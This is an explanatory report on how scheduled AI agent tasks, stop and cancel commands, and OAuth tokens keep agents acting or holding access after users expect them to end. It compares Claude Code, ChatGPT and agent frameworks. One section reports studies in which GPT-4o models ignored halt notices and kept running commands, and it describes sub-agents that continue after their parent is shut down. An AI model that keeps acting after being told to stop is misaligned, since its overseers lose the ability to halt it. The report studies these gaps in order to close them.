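The agent acts with the permissions of the user who created the task. Its code changes appear under her GitHub name, and its Slack messages come from her account. Colleagues may think she wrote them, but a puzzled reply from one of them could also alert her that the task is still running.

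Anthropic includes all of the user's connectors in a new task unless they remove some, so a task meant only to label bug reports could also post to Slack. Users can create cloud tasks with the terminal command /schedule. In November 2026, Anthropic added a warning to this command that appears when a new task gets connectors the user didn't ask for.

### Claude Code's three schedulers

Claude Code users can schedule tasks in the cloud, in the desktop app, or with /loop, a command that repeats a prompt within one session. The table combines the comparison in Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* with details from the company's guides to each scheduler.

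| | Cloud task | Desktop task | /loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it normally runs | Anthropic's servers | The user's computer | The user's computer |
| Must the computer be on? | No | Yes, and awake | Yes, and awake |
| What must stay open? | Nothing | The desktop app | The session, in a terminal or in the background |
| Does it ask permission during a run? | Rarely | Depends on the task's settings | Follows the session's settings |
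| Shortest interval | One hour | One minute | One minute |
| Fixed expiry for recurring tasks | None given | None given | Seven days after creation |

The desktop app lists cloud and local tasks on the same page, but only cloud tasks keep running when the user closes her laptop. In one version of the form for creating a task, the "Only on this computer" switch, which makes the task local, is under "Advanced settings".

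A local task that misses its time may run later. When the computer wakes or the app starts, Anthropic's desktop scheduler checks the past seven days for missed runs and starts one catch-up run for the most recent. A daily task that missed six days runs once, and a task due at nine in the morning might run at eleven at night. A user who saw that the task hadn't run at nine and did the job herself could find that the agent has done it again. The app shows a notification when a catch-up run starts, and the task's history lists the reason for each skipped run.

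### What ends a /loop task

A programmer might type "/loop 5m check the deploy" to have the agent check every five minutes whether a new version of her software is live. If she leaves out the interval, the agent decides after each check how long to wait before the next one, between one minute and one hour. Anthropic calls this a self-paced loop.

A recurring /loop task runs one last time seven days after its creation and then deletes itself. Anthropic explains that this limit "bounds how long a forgotten loop can run." Reading the results every day doesn't extend the task, so anyone who needs it for longer has to cancel and recreate it or use another scheduler. A loop that runs every five minutes could run 7 × 24 × 12 = 2,016 times before it expires if the computer stays awake and the agent isn't busy with something else.

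Closing the terminal stops a loop in a foreground session, but resuming the conversation may restart it. Suppose the programmer starts an hourly loop on Monday morning and closes the terminal on Tuesday. On Thursday she resumes the same conversation to look something up, and Claude Code restores the task, though it would not have restored a self-paced loop. According to Anthropic, the agent skips the runs it missed and starts again with the next one due. The loop then continues until the following Monday if she leaves the session open.

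Pressing Esc while a self-paced loop is waiting for its next round ends the loop. It doesn't end a loop with a fixed interval, or a task the programmer created by asking the agent in ordinary words. She has to ask the agent to cancel those, or let them expire. Someone used to ending self-paced loops with Esc could press it during an hourly loop and believe for up to an hour that the loop had ended. A self-paced loop in a background session continues if she detaches without pressing Esc.

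That loop also stops if the session's process has crashed when the next round is due. Claude Code adds a notice to the transcript once the process restarts, but she has to open the session to see it.

### How the rules changed during 2026

When /loop was new, its tasks lasted three days, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic turns Claude Code into a background worker with local scheduled tasks*. In the March blog post *Claude Code Deep Dive*, the-gigi (2026) told programmers that closing the terminal made all their scheduled tasks vanish. An early version of Anthropic's comparison table also showed that /loop tasks didn't survive a restart.

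That advice soon went out of date. On April 15, Claude Code began restoring unexpired tasks when a user resumed a session, according to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026). Two days later, Anthropic released a version that let users cancel a loop's next round by pressing Esc and corrected the exit confirmation message, which had described one-time tasks as recurring. Esc still didn't always work, as tryumanshow's *Claude Code Changelog* lists a later fix for loops that kept their next round after the user pressed the key.

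The limit is now seven days. A programmer who learned the rules in March could start a loop on a Friday and expect it to expire by Monday, but it can now run until the following Friday. Someone used to the seven-day limit could make the opposite mistake with CodeBuddy Code, another coding agent with a /loop command, which clears recurring tasks after three days, according to WorkBuddy's *Scheduled Tasks*.

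When the agent finished a round of a self-paced loop without setting a time for the next, Claude Code used to schedule another attempt about 20 minutes later. On November 6, Anthropic changed this so that the loop ends, unless the user has chosen to keep the old behavior. Anthropic's scheduling guide still describes the extra attempt, so a careful reader could expect a loop to resume when it has already ended.

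The November release also added a warning for loops that users start in cloud sessions. The timer for such a loop stops when its container, the temporary computing environment on the server, shuts down. Users who have learned that cloud tasks continue after they leave could easily expect the same of these loops. Claude Code now offers a version that continues after the container shuts down.

### ChatGPT's scheduled and event-triggered tasks

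OpenAI gives no fixed lifetime for scheduled tasks in ChatGPT, but several things can pause them, including archiving or deleting a task's chat. A user who archives old conversations to tidy her sidebar could therefore stop her morning briefing without meaning to. Deleting a task doesn't delete its chat.

OpenAI also warns that "unattended tasks may automatically pause after a period of inactivity," as 9to5Mac quoted it when the company introduced its current scheduling page, but it doesn't explain what counts as inactivity. The Decoder's *ChatGPT keeps creeping toward becoming your AI personal assistant* took this to mean that tasks pause if the user goes inactive. It could also mean that a task pauses if the user ignores that task, which would affect someone who chats with ChatGPT every day but never opens the task's results. Neither article gives the length of the period.

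A scheduled task in ChatGPT can run at most once an hour, or 24 times a day. A user's event-triggered tasks, which respond to activity in Gmail, Slack or GitHub, can together run up to 30 times an hour and 720 times a day. ChatGPT may group several events into one run, so it could handle more than 720 emails a day.

An event-triggered task is also harder to check on. If a daily task's next run time passes with no result, something is wrong, but a task that waits for an email has no run time to check against. If an event-triggered task stops responding, OpenAI advises the user to look for a pause or a pending approval on the "Scheduled" page and to make sure the app is still connected.

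Sharing a task can create copies that the original user doesn't control. Anyone who schedules a task from a shared link gets a separate copy that uses their own accounts. If the original user deletes the link, the original task and the copies remain.

### Tasks the user did not knowingly create

Users can have a scheduled task they never asked for. OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT* describes a feature that lets people in the United States connect their financial accounts and ask questions about spending, bills and investments. When they connect an account, OpenAI may add a task called "Weekly finances update". It may also add the task for people who already use the feature, who may receive a one-time notification.

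Someone who connected her bank account to ask one question could reasonably believe that ChatGPT looks at her finances only when she asks. She would learn otherwise from the weekly update, if she sees it. She can pause or delete the task on the "Scheduled" page. Turning off ChatGPT's notifications would probably hide the updates without stopping the task, and OpenAI tells users they don't need to do this. The task's stated purpose is to send the user information, so the likely harm is to her privacy or peace of mind, not her bank balance.

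People can also create a recurring job without thinking of it as one. In OpenAI's example, a user writes "Let me know when my package is delivered," and ChatGPT sets up an hourly check of the user's Gmail. The confirmation message includes this schedule, but a user who reads it quickly may remember asking for a single message.

If a programmer types /loop with nothing after it and hasn't written her own default instructions, the agent continues any unfinished work from the conversation, deals with comments and failed tests on her current code changes, and looks for bugs when nothing else is pending. Anthropic limits it to this kind of work, and it may push or delete something only to continue what she has already authorized in the session.

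### Approval when nobody is there

When a run needs approval and the user is away, some products pause it until she responds, while others treat her having created the task as approval.

AWS's FinOps Agent, a preview product that helps companies manage their cloud-computing costs, asks for approval only in some cases, depending on what started the work. According to AWS's *Task management*, the agent asks before creating a ticket in Jira, a work-tracking system, if the user requested the ticket in a chat or as a one-time task, but not if a scheduled or event-triggered automation creates it. AWS treats setting up the automation as approval for every later run, so that the work can finish without anyone present.

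An automation that a user set up in January could still be creating Jira tickets in June without asking her. She may believe that the agent never creates tickets without her approval, because in chat it asks before each one. Her experience with Slack wouldn't mislead her in this way, because the agent posts there without asking in both chat and automations. She can review everything the agent has done in the task history, but she may not think to look.

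Anthropic doesn't count the saved prompt of a cloud task as consent to particular actions, but the user doesn't have to approve most of them. Cloud runs normally start in "auto mode", in which a second AI model allows or blocks actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. Some actions still require an answer from the user, and if the second model blocks the agent too many times, the run stops and waits for the user. However, Anthropic's comparison table lists cloud tasks as having no permission prompts. A user who relied on it could spend a day waiting for a report without realizing that the agent needed a response.

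Local tasks in the desktop app can stall in the same way. To prevent this, Anthropic recommends running a new task once by hand and choosing "always allow" at each prompt. Future runs then skip most of the prompts, but the approvals from that first run can authorize actions for months. The user can withdraw them on the task's page.

A ChatGPT task may need approval before it sends a message or changes data in another service, and it pauses until the user reviews the action. An event-triggered task with a limit of 720 runs a day could therefore pause at the first email it tries to answer. Since November, programmers have been able to set Claude Code's terminal sessions to refuse any action that would otherwise wait for approval. The agent can then continue with the rest of the job, but the result may be incomplete.

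### Forgotten jobs and silent stops

An automatic limit helps because it works even if the user has forgotten the task. The blog essay *The Recurring Task Your Agent Scheduled With Nobody To Inherit* (tianpan.co) argues that the person who creates a recurring task rarely knows when it should end. People ask for a weekly task because they expect it to stay useful, and the essay predicts that they will tell the agent to leave it running if asked for an end date. In its example, a user asks to be reminded every Tuesday to check a connection between two systems. Six months later the user has changed teams and the connection is obsolete, but the task still runs.

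The essay adds that people who set up a recurring job themselves had to learn where it was stored, whereas someone who asks an agent gets only a confirmation. This is plausible, but the essay cites no study of what users remember or how they answer when an agent asks for an end date. ChatGPT and Claude Code both have lists of users' tasks, contrary to the essay's claim that users have no list to consult, although neither list covers everything. For instance, Codex's recurring jobs are separate from ChatGPT's scheduled tasks, so clearing one list may leave the other untouched.

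The company doesn't know when a job should end either. A seven-day limit is far too long for checking on a software build that takes 20 minutes, and too short for watching a project that lasts a month. A programmer who relies on /loop for the month-long project will hear nothing for the last three weeks, because the task will have expired. If the agent had been reporting only problems, she could easily assume that all is well.

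Pausing inactive tasks may do the most harm to jobs that watch for rare events. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT to tell her when a consulate appointment becomes available, and none does for six weeks. ChatGPT's monitoring tasks send a notification only when they find a relevant change, so she has no reason to open the task during that time. Software that measures activity by whether anyone views a task would classify this one as abandoned. OpenAI doesn't say whether its system measures activity this way.

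Other rules stop a task because something it needs is missing. A cloud task in Claude Code that loses its connection to GitHub skips runs, then resumes by itself if the user reconnects within 72 hours. After that it turns off, and reconnecting GitHub alone doesn't restart it. Anthropic also suspends a user's cloud tasks while her subscription is paused, and she has to turn them back on afterwards. Someone who has fixed the connection or resumed paying might well assume that the tasks have resumed too.

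Even a list of completed runs can be misleading, because Anthropic marks a cloud run as "Succeeded" if the session ended without Claude Code reporting a failure, whether or not the agent did what the user asked. If the agent couldn't reach a website or lacked a tool it needed, the user has to open the transcript to find out.

An end condition can work better than an end date. ChatGPT's monitoring tasks can stop when a condition is met, and a user who couldn't choose an end date for her package alert knows it should end when the package arrives. The task would also need a time limit in case the package is lost. If she were asked shortly before that limit whether to continue, she would be better able to answer than when she set up the alert.

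Tasks under /loop expire after seven days, but how long the limit should be depends on the job. If an agent only checks that last night's backup worked, an extra month of checks does little harm, while if the checks stop silently, the user could be left without a backup when she needs one. If the agent edits files that her colleagues share, an extra month could do more harm than stopping early.

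## Software tests: whether stop and cancel end the work

Pressing the right stop button usually prevents an agent from starting anything new, but the user may still be wrong to believe that the work has ended, because an action already under way can finish after the screen shows that the agent has stopped. Most tests of this have looked at frameworks, the ready-made software that programmers use to build agents. A framework typically supplies the loop that sends messages to a model and runs the tools the model calls, so a gap in how one framework handles stopping can appear in many products.

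### How a cancellation reaches the agent

The stop button and the program doing the work are often on different computers. Pressing the button typically changes a saved status from, say, "running" to "stopping". The program checks that status from time to time and shuts down if it has changed. If the program is waiting for a two-minute tool call and doesn't check until the call returns, the task can continue for up to two minutes after the user presses stop.

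According to *Background execution*, from Google's framework Genkit, a running background task has the status "pending", and a request to abort it changes this to "aborting". The worker detects the change by subscribing to the saved status, then stops and records the task as "aborted", along with the progress it had saved. Genkit therefore requires a storage system that supports such subscriptions.

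The abort command returns the status the task had before the request, which is "pending" if the task was still running. An app that showed "Stopped" as soon as the command returned would have the same fault as the valve indicator at Three Mile Island. The app should show "Stopping" until the status becomes "aborted".

A program can also stop waiting for a task without stopping the task. In Genkit, a time limit on the wait command ends only the wait. If an app then displays "timed out", the user may think the agent has stopped when it is still working.

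Even a worker that stops at once can't take back a request it has already sent to another company's server. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, a program whose request has timed out should cancel it and stop waiting for a response. But Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), who compared the documentation of seven frameworks and protocols in *Airlock*, found that the program at the other end may ignore the cancellation and "is not obligated to actually stop the work". A2A, a protocol that lets agents give each other tasks, guarantees only an attempt to cancel. In Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, agents that have already received a message carry on after someone cancels the job they belong to. CrewAI has no stop command, only limits on time and number of steps.

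### Asking the model to stop

A user may also type "stop" into the chat. In some products that message simply goes to the AI model, which may not act on it.

In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, a routine check of a server's disk space, memory and load. After its first or second command, the model received a notice to halt. In 20 runs the notice was in the command's output, and the models never mentioned it. In another 20 it was a message in the conversation, and they mentioned it every time. They didn't stop in any of the 40 runs, and ran about two and a half more commands on average. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of its runs.

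Munirathinam then changed the surrounding program to end the loop itself when the notice appeared. This worked in all 120 runs, across six models. When the program relied on the models to stop on the same task, they did so 23% of the time.

These models were old by the end of 2026, and newer ones may obey more reliably. The notice was also formal and written on behalf of the server's operator, and a model might respond differently to a plain "stop" typed by its user. Ending the loop in the program avoids both uncertainties, but it prevents only the next step. A command already running has to be stopped another way.

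### Khan's tests of six frameworks

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, July 2026) tested what happens to a stop or cancel command in six open-source frameworks. Five are for Python, and the sixth, LangGraph.js, is the JavaScript version of LangGraph.

Khan tested how the framework behaves once a tool is running, so the test programs didn't use an AI model. Each program started a tool that simulated an action such as sending an email. The tool added a line to a log at the point where a real action would take effect. Khan cancelled the run while the tool was working, or let a deadline pass, and checked whether the line still appeared after the program was notified of the cancellation or timeout. Khan decided in advance what would count as a failure and got the same results in at least three separate computing environments.

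The results depended on how the tool ran. Python can run a tool on a worker thread alongside the main program, and cancelling the main program's work doesn't interrupt that thread. An asynchronous tool pauses at certain points and returns control, which lets the framework cancel it.

| Framework | Run cancelled, tool on a worker thread | Run cancelled, asynchronous tool | Deadline passed |
|---|---|---|---|
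| LangGraph | Action still happened | Action prevented | Action still happened |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Action still happened | No result | Action prevented |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Action still happened | Action prevented | Action still happened |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Action still happened | Action prevented | Prevented for asynchronous tools; other tools can't have a time limit |
| CrewAI | Action still happened | No result | Action still happened, and the timeout error came only afterwards |
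| LangGraph.js | Doesn't apply | Action still happened | Action still happened |

In all five Python frameworks, a tool running on a worker thread completed its action after the program had received notice that the run was cancelled. LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan tested them with a deadline set in ordinary Python. The OpenAI framework does not allow a time limit on a tool that it couldn't interrupt, which prevents one false assurance, that the tool will stop when time runs out.

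Khan also tested Temporal, a system for running long jobs reliably, and got opposite results from two versions of the same tool. One version sent Temporal regular status updates while it worked, received the cancellation through them, and took no further action. The other never sent updates, and its action took effect after the cancellation. A user pressing the same button in two apps could get different results because of a programming choice she can't see.

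It is debatable whether these results are defects. Khan judges the frameworks by whether anything more happens once the program has learned of the stop, a standard that their names and documentation imply but don't formally promise. Khan leaves it to each framework's developers to say whether the behavior is intended. But Zhan and colleagues found that the OpenAI framework's materials describe ordinary, non-asynchronous tools as continuing after a cancellation. A programmer who reads that warning can design around the behavior, but the person using the finished app probably never sees it.

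A finished application can also report that a command has stopped while the command keeps running. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, tested Crewroom, Joshi's own desktop app for running agents. In each of three attempts, Joshi pressed Ctrl+C four seconds into a 30-second command. The app immediately reported that the command was "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end and made its change. In a single test of a three-second time limit, the app reported a timeout, yet the command finished and held up the app for 45 seconds.

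Killing the whole program ended the command, again in three attempts out of three. Force-quitting was therefore more effective than stopping in this app, though Joshi saw tools keep running after a crash in other apps. Crewroom is a private app, and its developer tested it with a scripted stand-in for the model, so the results are weak evidence about better-known products. They do show that an app can report a command as aborted while the command is still running.

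### How often an action outlives the stop

A test like Khan's can show what a given version of the software does under set conditions, but not how often users meet the problem, because the tester chooses a slow tool and cancels at the worst moment. In ordinary use, the problem arises only if someone presses stop while a tool is running, the framework can't interrupt that kind of tool, and the action matters.

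Judging by Joshi's own logs, people press stop fairly often. Over about three weeks, one person using Crewroom stopped 40 turns while 320 finished, or one stop for every eight completed turns. The logs don't show how many of those stops came during an action with lasting effects.

Users often press stop because they have just seen the agent begin something they don't want, which is when a call that changes something is most likely to be under way. They therefore probably press stop during such calls more often than they would by chance. For example, with invented numbers, if an agent worked for 60 seconds and spent three of them on these calls, a user who pressed stop at a random moment would catch one 5% of the time.

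Khan gives another reason to think the worst failures are uncommon. On τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, GPT-4o and a Claude model mostly made consequential calls one at a time. GPT-4o sent two or more together in nine of the 52 batches that contained such a call, and Claude never did. Khan therefore calls the gap "latent" on ordinary tasks, meaning that it exists but the models rarely make calls in a way that exposes it.

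That qualification concerns a different failure in the study, in which one action goes ahead while another waits for the user's approval. This failure requires at least two calls at once, but an action can continue after a cancellation with only one call in progress. Because the models tend to make one call at a time, a user who presses stop usually has one action to worry about instead of several. That pattern may not hold for every task. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs with two independent steps, such as releasing software and notifying the team, it sent both calls together in all 500 runs.

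### Refusing actions that arrive late

Khan proposes leaving the frameworks unchanged and enforcing the stop where tools are called. Each tool must get permission from a separate program, SoundGate, immediately before acting. When the user cancels a run, SoundGate marks it as cancelled and rejects every later request from it. A leftover thread can keep calculating, but it can't send the email. In Khan's tests, this blocked the late action on all six frameworks.

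Khan ran 20 customer-service tasks with SoundGate in place. It allowed all 20 changes the agent tried to make and added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each. The slowest check took 3.3 milliseconds, while the tasks typically lasted 30 to 40 seconds. Khan calls the result a first signal, and 20 tasks are too few to rule out an occasional wrongful refusal.

SoundGate controls only the tools that request its permission before acting, so if a programmer forgets to connect one, pressing stop won't block it. Khan describes ways to have the operating system block unconnected tools, but they take more work to set up. If SoundGate goes down, the connected tools can't act, which is safer than letting everything through but could halt a job the user wants. SoundGate also can't recall an action it has already allowed, such as a payment request sent a second before the user pressed stop.

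### An example with three actions

Suppose a user asks an agent to organize a team lunch by adding it to a shared calendar, paying the restaurant a $200 deposit, and emailing the team. She notices that the agent has picked the wrong Friday and presses stop. By then, the agent has added the calendar entry and sent the payment request, but it hasn't received a reply to the request or begun the email.

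| Action | State when she presses stop | A truthful message |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar entry | Finished | "Lunch was added to the team calendar for Friday the 12th and is still there." |
| Deposit | Sent but unconfirmed | "A $200 payment was requested at 2:03. It may have gone through. Check before paying again." |
| Email to the team | Not begun | "The email was not sent and will not be." |

"Stopped" alone would be true of the agent's next steps but could mislead her about the calendar and the deposit. "Cancelled" would be worse, because she might think the restaurant hadn't received her money and pay again. The promise about the email is safe to make only after the worker confirms it has stopped.

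To produce these messages, the software needs a record of what it has tried to do. Joshi recommends saving each consequential call before it starts and each result before showing it. A call with a saved result has finished, a saved call without a result has an unknown outcome, and a call that was never saved hasn't begun. After a crash, Crewroom can label a call that never started "outcome unknown", which makes the user waste time checking on something that can't have happened. This is less dangerous than telling her that a payment didn't happen when it did.

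*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that even an error reply over the web doesn't prove that nothing happened. The restaurant's payment service might have taken the money and then failed while preparing its reply. If the service keeps a record of each request under a reference number, the agent can check later whether the payment went through. Without such a record, the agent can't find out from its own log.

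If she corrects the date and tells the agent to continue, an agent built with Genkit wouldn't repeat the calendar entry, because Genkit resumes an aborted task from the last completed round of tool calls. But the deposit wasn't part of a completed round, so the agent could pay it again unless it first checks whether the payment went through or the payment service recognizes the duplicate.

### Stopping future actions and undoing past ones

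Pressing stop doesn't undo what an agent has already done in the outside world. If the agent has added a calendar entry, the entry stays until somebody removes it. Cancelling a run in Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) also leaves the agent's record of its work intact, according to ADK's *Cancel agent runs*. The document presents this as a benefit because the user doesn't lose what the agent has finished.

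How well an agent's actions can be undone depends on what it did. *Atomix* (2026), a system for managing agents' actions, gives the example of a trip in which the agent can get a refund on a flight hold and cancel a hotel reservation for a fee, but cannot unsend a confirmation email. The reversing action can also fail, and it needs its own permission. If the user withdraws the agent's access to her accounts as soon as she presses stop, she protects herself against further actions, but she may have to delete a calendar entry and ask for the refund herself.

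Some frameworks, including LangGraph, can return an agent's own saved state to an earlier point. This doesn't undo the agent's work, though it is easy to think it does. The restaurant would still have the deposit, but the restored agent might have no record of paying it. Zhan and colleagues note that replaying from the earlier point runs every later step again.

Another approach is to delay outside actions so that there is less to undo. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that can roll back local changes, such as edits to files, and holds outside actions until the whole piece of work has passed its checks. If the user stops the work before then, the system discards the held actions. In the lunch example, neither the payment nor the email would have gone out before she noticed the wrong date. The drawback is that the agent can't get a reply to a request that is still being held, so it couldn't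 wait for the restaurant to confirm the table before writing the email.

Ding and colleagues found a mechanism for rolling back an agent's actions in only 27 of the 435 works they surveyed. None of those works measured how well an agent's outside actions could be rolled back after its permission had lapsed, which a user would need if they withdrew access and later discovered an unwanted payment.

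## Protocols and audits: how long an agent's access lasts

For most connected accounts, an agent's residual authority (the permission it keeps after its task ends) depends on tokens that the user never sees and whose lifetimes the account provider sets. A user who knows exactly when a task ended can still be wrong by months about when the agent's access ended.

### How an agent gets and keeps access

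*OAuth 2.0* (Hardt, 2012) sets out the basic procedure. After the user signs in at, for example, her email provider and approves the permissions, the provider sends her browser back to the agent's software with a short-lived code. The software exchanges the code for an access token and usually a refresh token, then includes the access token with every request to read or change her mail. The email service checks the token but not whether she still has the agent open.

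When the access token expires, the service answers the next request with an error. According to *Refresh Tokens*, a guide for programmers, the software then sends the refresh token to the provider, receives a new access token and tries again. The provider may also send a new refresh token. The user takes no part in this. An access token's short life therefore limits what a thief can do with a stolen copy, but not how long the agent keeps its access.

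How long an agent keeps its access depends on the provider's rules for refresh tokens. According to Google's developer documentation in 2025, a refresh token stopped working if the app didn't use it for six months. Microsoft gave most apps 90 days but supplied a new token each time the app used the old one, so an app in regular use could keep its access indefinitely. Access tokens lasted about an hour at Google and 60 to 90 minutes at Microsoft.

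Inactivity limits like these don't stop a forgotten job that is still running. If a user connects an agent once and never runs it again, its access lapses after some months. But an agent that still sorts her inbox every morning uses its refresh token each time, so it never reaches the limit.

### A task that ends at noon

Suppose an agent finishes a one-off job at noon on Monday, June 1, just after receiving an access token that lasts an hour. Its refresh token lasts one year after the access token expires, which *Refresh Token Grant* gives as the default in one OAuth software library. The user disconnects the agent three weeks after the job ends.

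| Time | What happens | Can the agent use the account? |
|---|---|---|
| June 1, noon | The task ends | Yes |
| June 1, 1:00 p.m. | The access token expires | Only after renewing it |
| June 22, 2:30 p.m. | The agent's software uses the refresh token to get another access token | Yes |
| June 22, 2:45 p.m. | The user disconnects the agent, and the provider revokes the refresh token | At some providers, until 3:30 |
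| June 22, 3:30 p.m. | The last access token expires | No |

The software might renew the token on June 22 because the agent's company copies her mail in the background, because of a bug, or because an intruder has taken over the software. For the three weeks before that, the agent had no working access token but could have obtained one at any time. If she had never disconnected the agent and the software had never renewed the token, the refresh token would have worked until the following June.

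### What ends access and what does not

This table assumes that the agent's company keeps the tokens on its own servers, which it must do for the agent to work while the user's devices are off.

| What the user does | Effect on the agent's access to her email |
|---|---|
| Closes the agent's app | None |
| Deletes the app, or signs out of it | Access ends only if the company discards or revokes the tokens |
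| Signs out of her email in a browser | Usually none, though an agent that works through that browser's login loses access |
| Changes her email password | Depends on the provider and the permissions |
| Disconnects the agent in her email account's settings | No more renewals; an existing access token may work until it expires |

Deleting an app from a phone doesn't reliably end its access to a user's email, because the email provider can't detect the deletion. The standard by Lodderstedt and colleagues relies on the app to send the revocation request. A deleted app can't send it, so the app company's servers have to detect the deletion and send the request instead.

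Even changing a password may not end an agent's access, because the agent never had the password and uses tokens instead. According to Google's documentation in 2025, a password change ended refresh tokens that included permission to use Gmail, so an agent with access only to a user's Google Calendar could have kept it. According to Microsoft's documentation at the time, tokens held by an app's own servers survived a password change. A user who learned from her Gmail account that a new password shuts agents out could therefore be wrong about her Microsoft work account.

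Disconnecting the agent at the provider is the most dependable step, but providers don't all revoke the same tokens. *Token Revocation*, a page for programmers from the printing service ezeep, says the service can revoke refresh tokens but not access tokens, which last up to an hour. The app isn't supposed to use a leftover access token after the revocation, but compliance depends on the app. Resend, an email service for programmers, has the same restriction, and its *Revoke Token* page says that a request to revoke an access token fails.

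Other providers revoke more than the token specified in the request. According to Connect2id's *OAuth 2.0 token revocation endpoint*, when one token is revoked, the company's server also revokes every other token the same app holds for that user and deletes any saved record of her consent. This leaves less behind, but it could also stop a job she wanted to keep. If one agent app both sorts her mail and prepares a weekly report from it, revoking the token for sorting would also end the reports.

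The chain can be longer when an agent passes work to other agents. OAuth has an extension that lets software exchange one token for another, perhaps with narrower permissions. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and Lee, 2026), a study of how well AI models keep track of withdrawn permissions, notes that the extension doesn't require a lasting link between the two tokens, though a provider can build one. HashiCorp's Vault, a system for managing credentials, normally revokes a token's "children" along with it, but programmers can create "orphan" tokens, which have no parent and aren't revoked this way. The user would need to know which kind her agent had handed out, and an ordinary account page is unlikely to show this.

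### An audit of 2,890 marketplace apps

Access can also outlast the company that received it. Offroad, which sells identity security, audited 2,890 OAuth apps, including 1,595 in Google's Workspace Marketplace and 1,295 in GitHub's marketplace. Help Net Security's *OAuth marketplace apps keep access after publishers vanish* reports that the auditors compared the permissions each app requested with its stated function. They also checked whether the publisher's website still worked, whether its domain was for sale, and whether security firms had flagged the domain as dangerous.

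They found dead publisher domains for 206 apps, or about 7%. For 89 apps, anyone could buy the publisher's domain from an ordinary registrar. A buyer could then send and receive email as the publisher and use "forgot password" links to take over its marketplace account. The apps' existing permissions would still work. A user who had read that the company behind her email assistant had closed might reasonably think its access had ended too. That access might go unused for a while, but whoever bought the domain could then take it over.

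Google and GitHub check a publisher's identity and domain before they list an app. Philip Shteyn, Offroad's chief technology officer, says they don't appear to check enough afterwards to notice when a domain has a new owner. Offroad reported its findings to both companies two weeks before publication. Both replied, but neither treated the matter as a security vulnerability that it had to fix immediately, and none of the reported apps had changed by publication.

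The audit also found 677 apps with at least one permission broader than their function required. Sometimes the developer had no narrower option. For example, Google offers no permission to edit spreadsheets without also being able to delete them, so an app that fills in one sheet must request permission to delete all of them. Such an app can do more harm if it keeps its access after the user no longer needs it.

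Offroad sells products for managing this kind of risk, and it chose what counted as a warning sign in its audit. Its headline figure of 918 apps (32%) with at least one warning sign combines apps whose publishers have vanished with apps that only request too much access. A business with a dead website may have moved to a new one. The total of at least 4.39 billion installs comes from rounded marketplace labels and doesn't measure how many people use the apps or how many tokens still work. Most of the apps weren't agents, although 49 used AI and had broad permission to change things. The audit is good evidence that marketplaces keep listing apps whose publishers have disappeared, but weaker evidence of how many users an intruder could reach through them.

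### Permissions that end with the task

Several researchers have proposed credentials that end even if the user forgets about them. In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) uses the title phrase to mean a temporary permission that an agent can still use after the part of the task that justified it has closed. The paper's PORTICO system sits between a coding agent's model and its tools and withdraws such permissions as the work proceeds.

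In one example, an agent has to add a time limit to a program and can at first use only one source file and its tests. When it finds that the change affects a second file, it asks for access, and PORTICO checks the request against a written contract for the task. If the contract allows it, PORTICO issues a temporary handle, a reference that the agent must present each time it reads or edits that file. When the tests pass, PORTICO cancels the handle. The agent may retain the file's name, but it can't open the file again without a new grant. Only events that the model can't fake, such as a test that PORTICO ran itself, can close or renew a grant, so the model's own statement that it has finished doesn't count.

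Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. In one test, both versions completed all ten tasks. When the agent then tried to read the file again, PORTICO refused every time and the other version allowed it every time. In six further cases with a live model, the agent was told to use its old permission to make an unwanted change, such as editing a file or contacting an outside server. It succeeded in all six cases without revocation and in none with it. Because Santos-Grueiro set up each attempt, these results show that revocation works, but not how often an agent would misuse an old permission on its own.

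The protection made some legitimate work fail. On a larger set of coding tasks, agents under PORTICO completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 under a fixed list of permissions that lasted for the whole run. Part of that gap comes from PORTICO's narrower permissions rather than their expiry. In a separate test on real software projects, which comes closer to measuring expiry alone, agents completed 31 of 42 runs when permissions expired and all 42 when they didn't. The failures came from contracts that closed a permission too early or gave no way to renew it, and from models that didn't request a new one. Santos-Grueiro argues that an unfinished task is at least visible, unlike leftover access. But if a job runs overnight, the user may not see the failure until morning.

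Most of these tests used Qwen3-Coder 30B, a fairly small model. Stronger models may lose less, since GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each completed three out of three tasks both with and without revocation. But these two and a third model had only nine runs with revocation between them, too few to confirm this. Somebody also has to write the contract, and the paper doesn't measure how long that takes. For the agent that sorts email at seven every morning, a contract could grant access at the start of each run and withdraw it at the end. The agent would then have no access for most of the day, but if the user forgot about the schedule, it would still regain access the next morning.

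### Credentials that lapse when the parent process stops

An agent can start other agents, known as sub-agents, and give them their own credentials. If someone shuts down the parent, the sub-agents may carry on. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, calls a sub-agent a zombie if it can still log in to services after the parent has been shut down or lost its authority.

Deochake, who works at the security company SentinelOne, proposes that the parent send out a signed signal, or heartbeat, at regular intervals. (These heartbeats are unrelated to the timers of the same name that wake some assistants.) A sub-agent must attach a recent heartbeat whenever it logs in to a service, and the service checks the signature and the age. The service needs only its own clock and a saved copy of the parent's public key, so the check works even when it can't reach a central authority.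 Once the parent stops sending heartbeats, the sub-agents' credentials stop working without anyone having to send a stop command.

The longest a zombie can last is

W + h + e

where W is the maximum age of a heartbeat, h is the interval between heartbeats, and e is the largest difference between the clocks. Deochake recommends an interval of 10 seconds and uses a maximum age of 30. Services count the age in whole intervals, which is why the interval adds to the total. If the parent sends a heartbeat at 12:00:00 and dies at once, a service will accept it for that interval and the next three, until 12:00:40. If the service's clock is five seconds slow, it accepts the heartbeat until 12:00:45.

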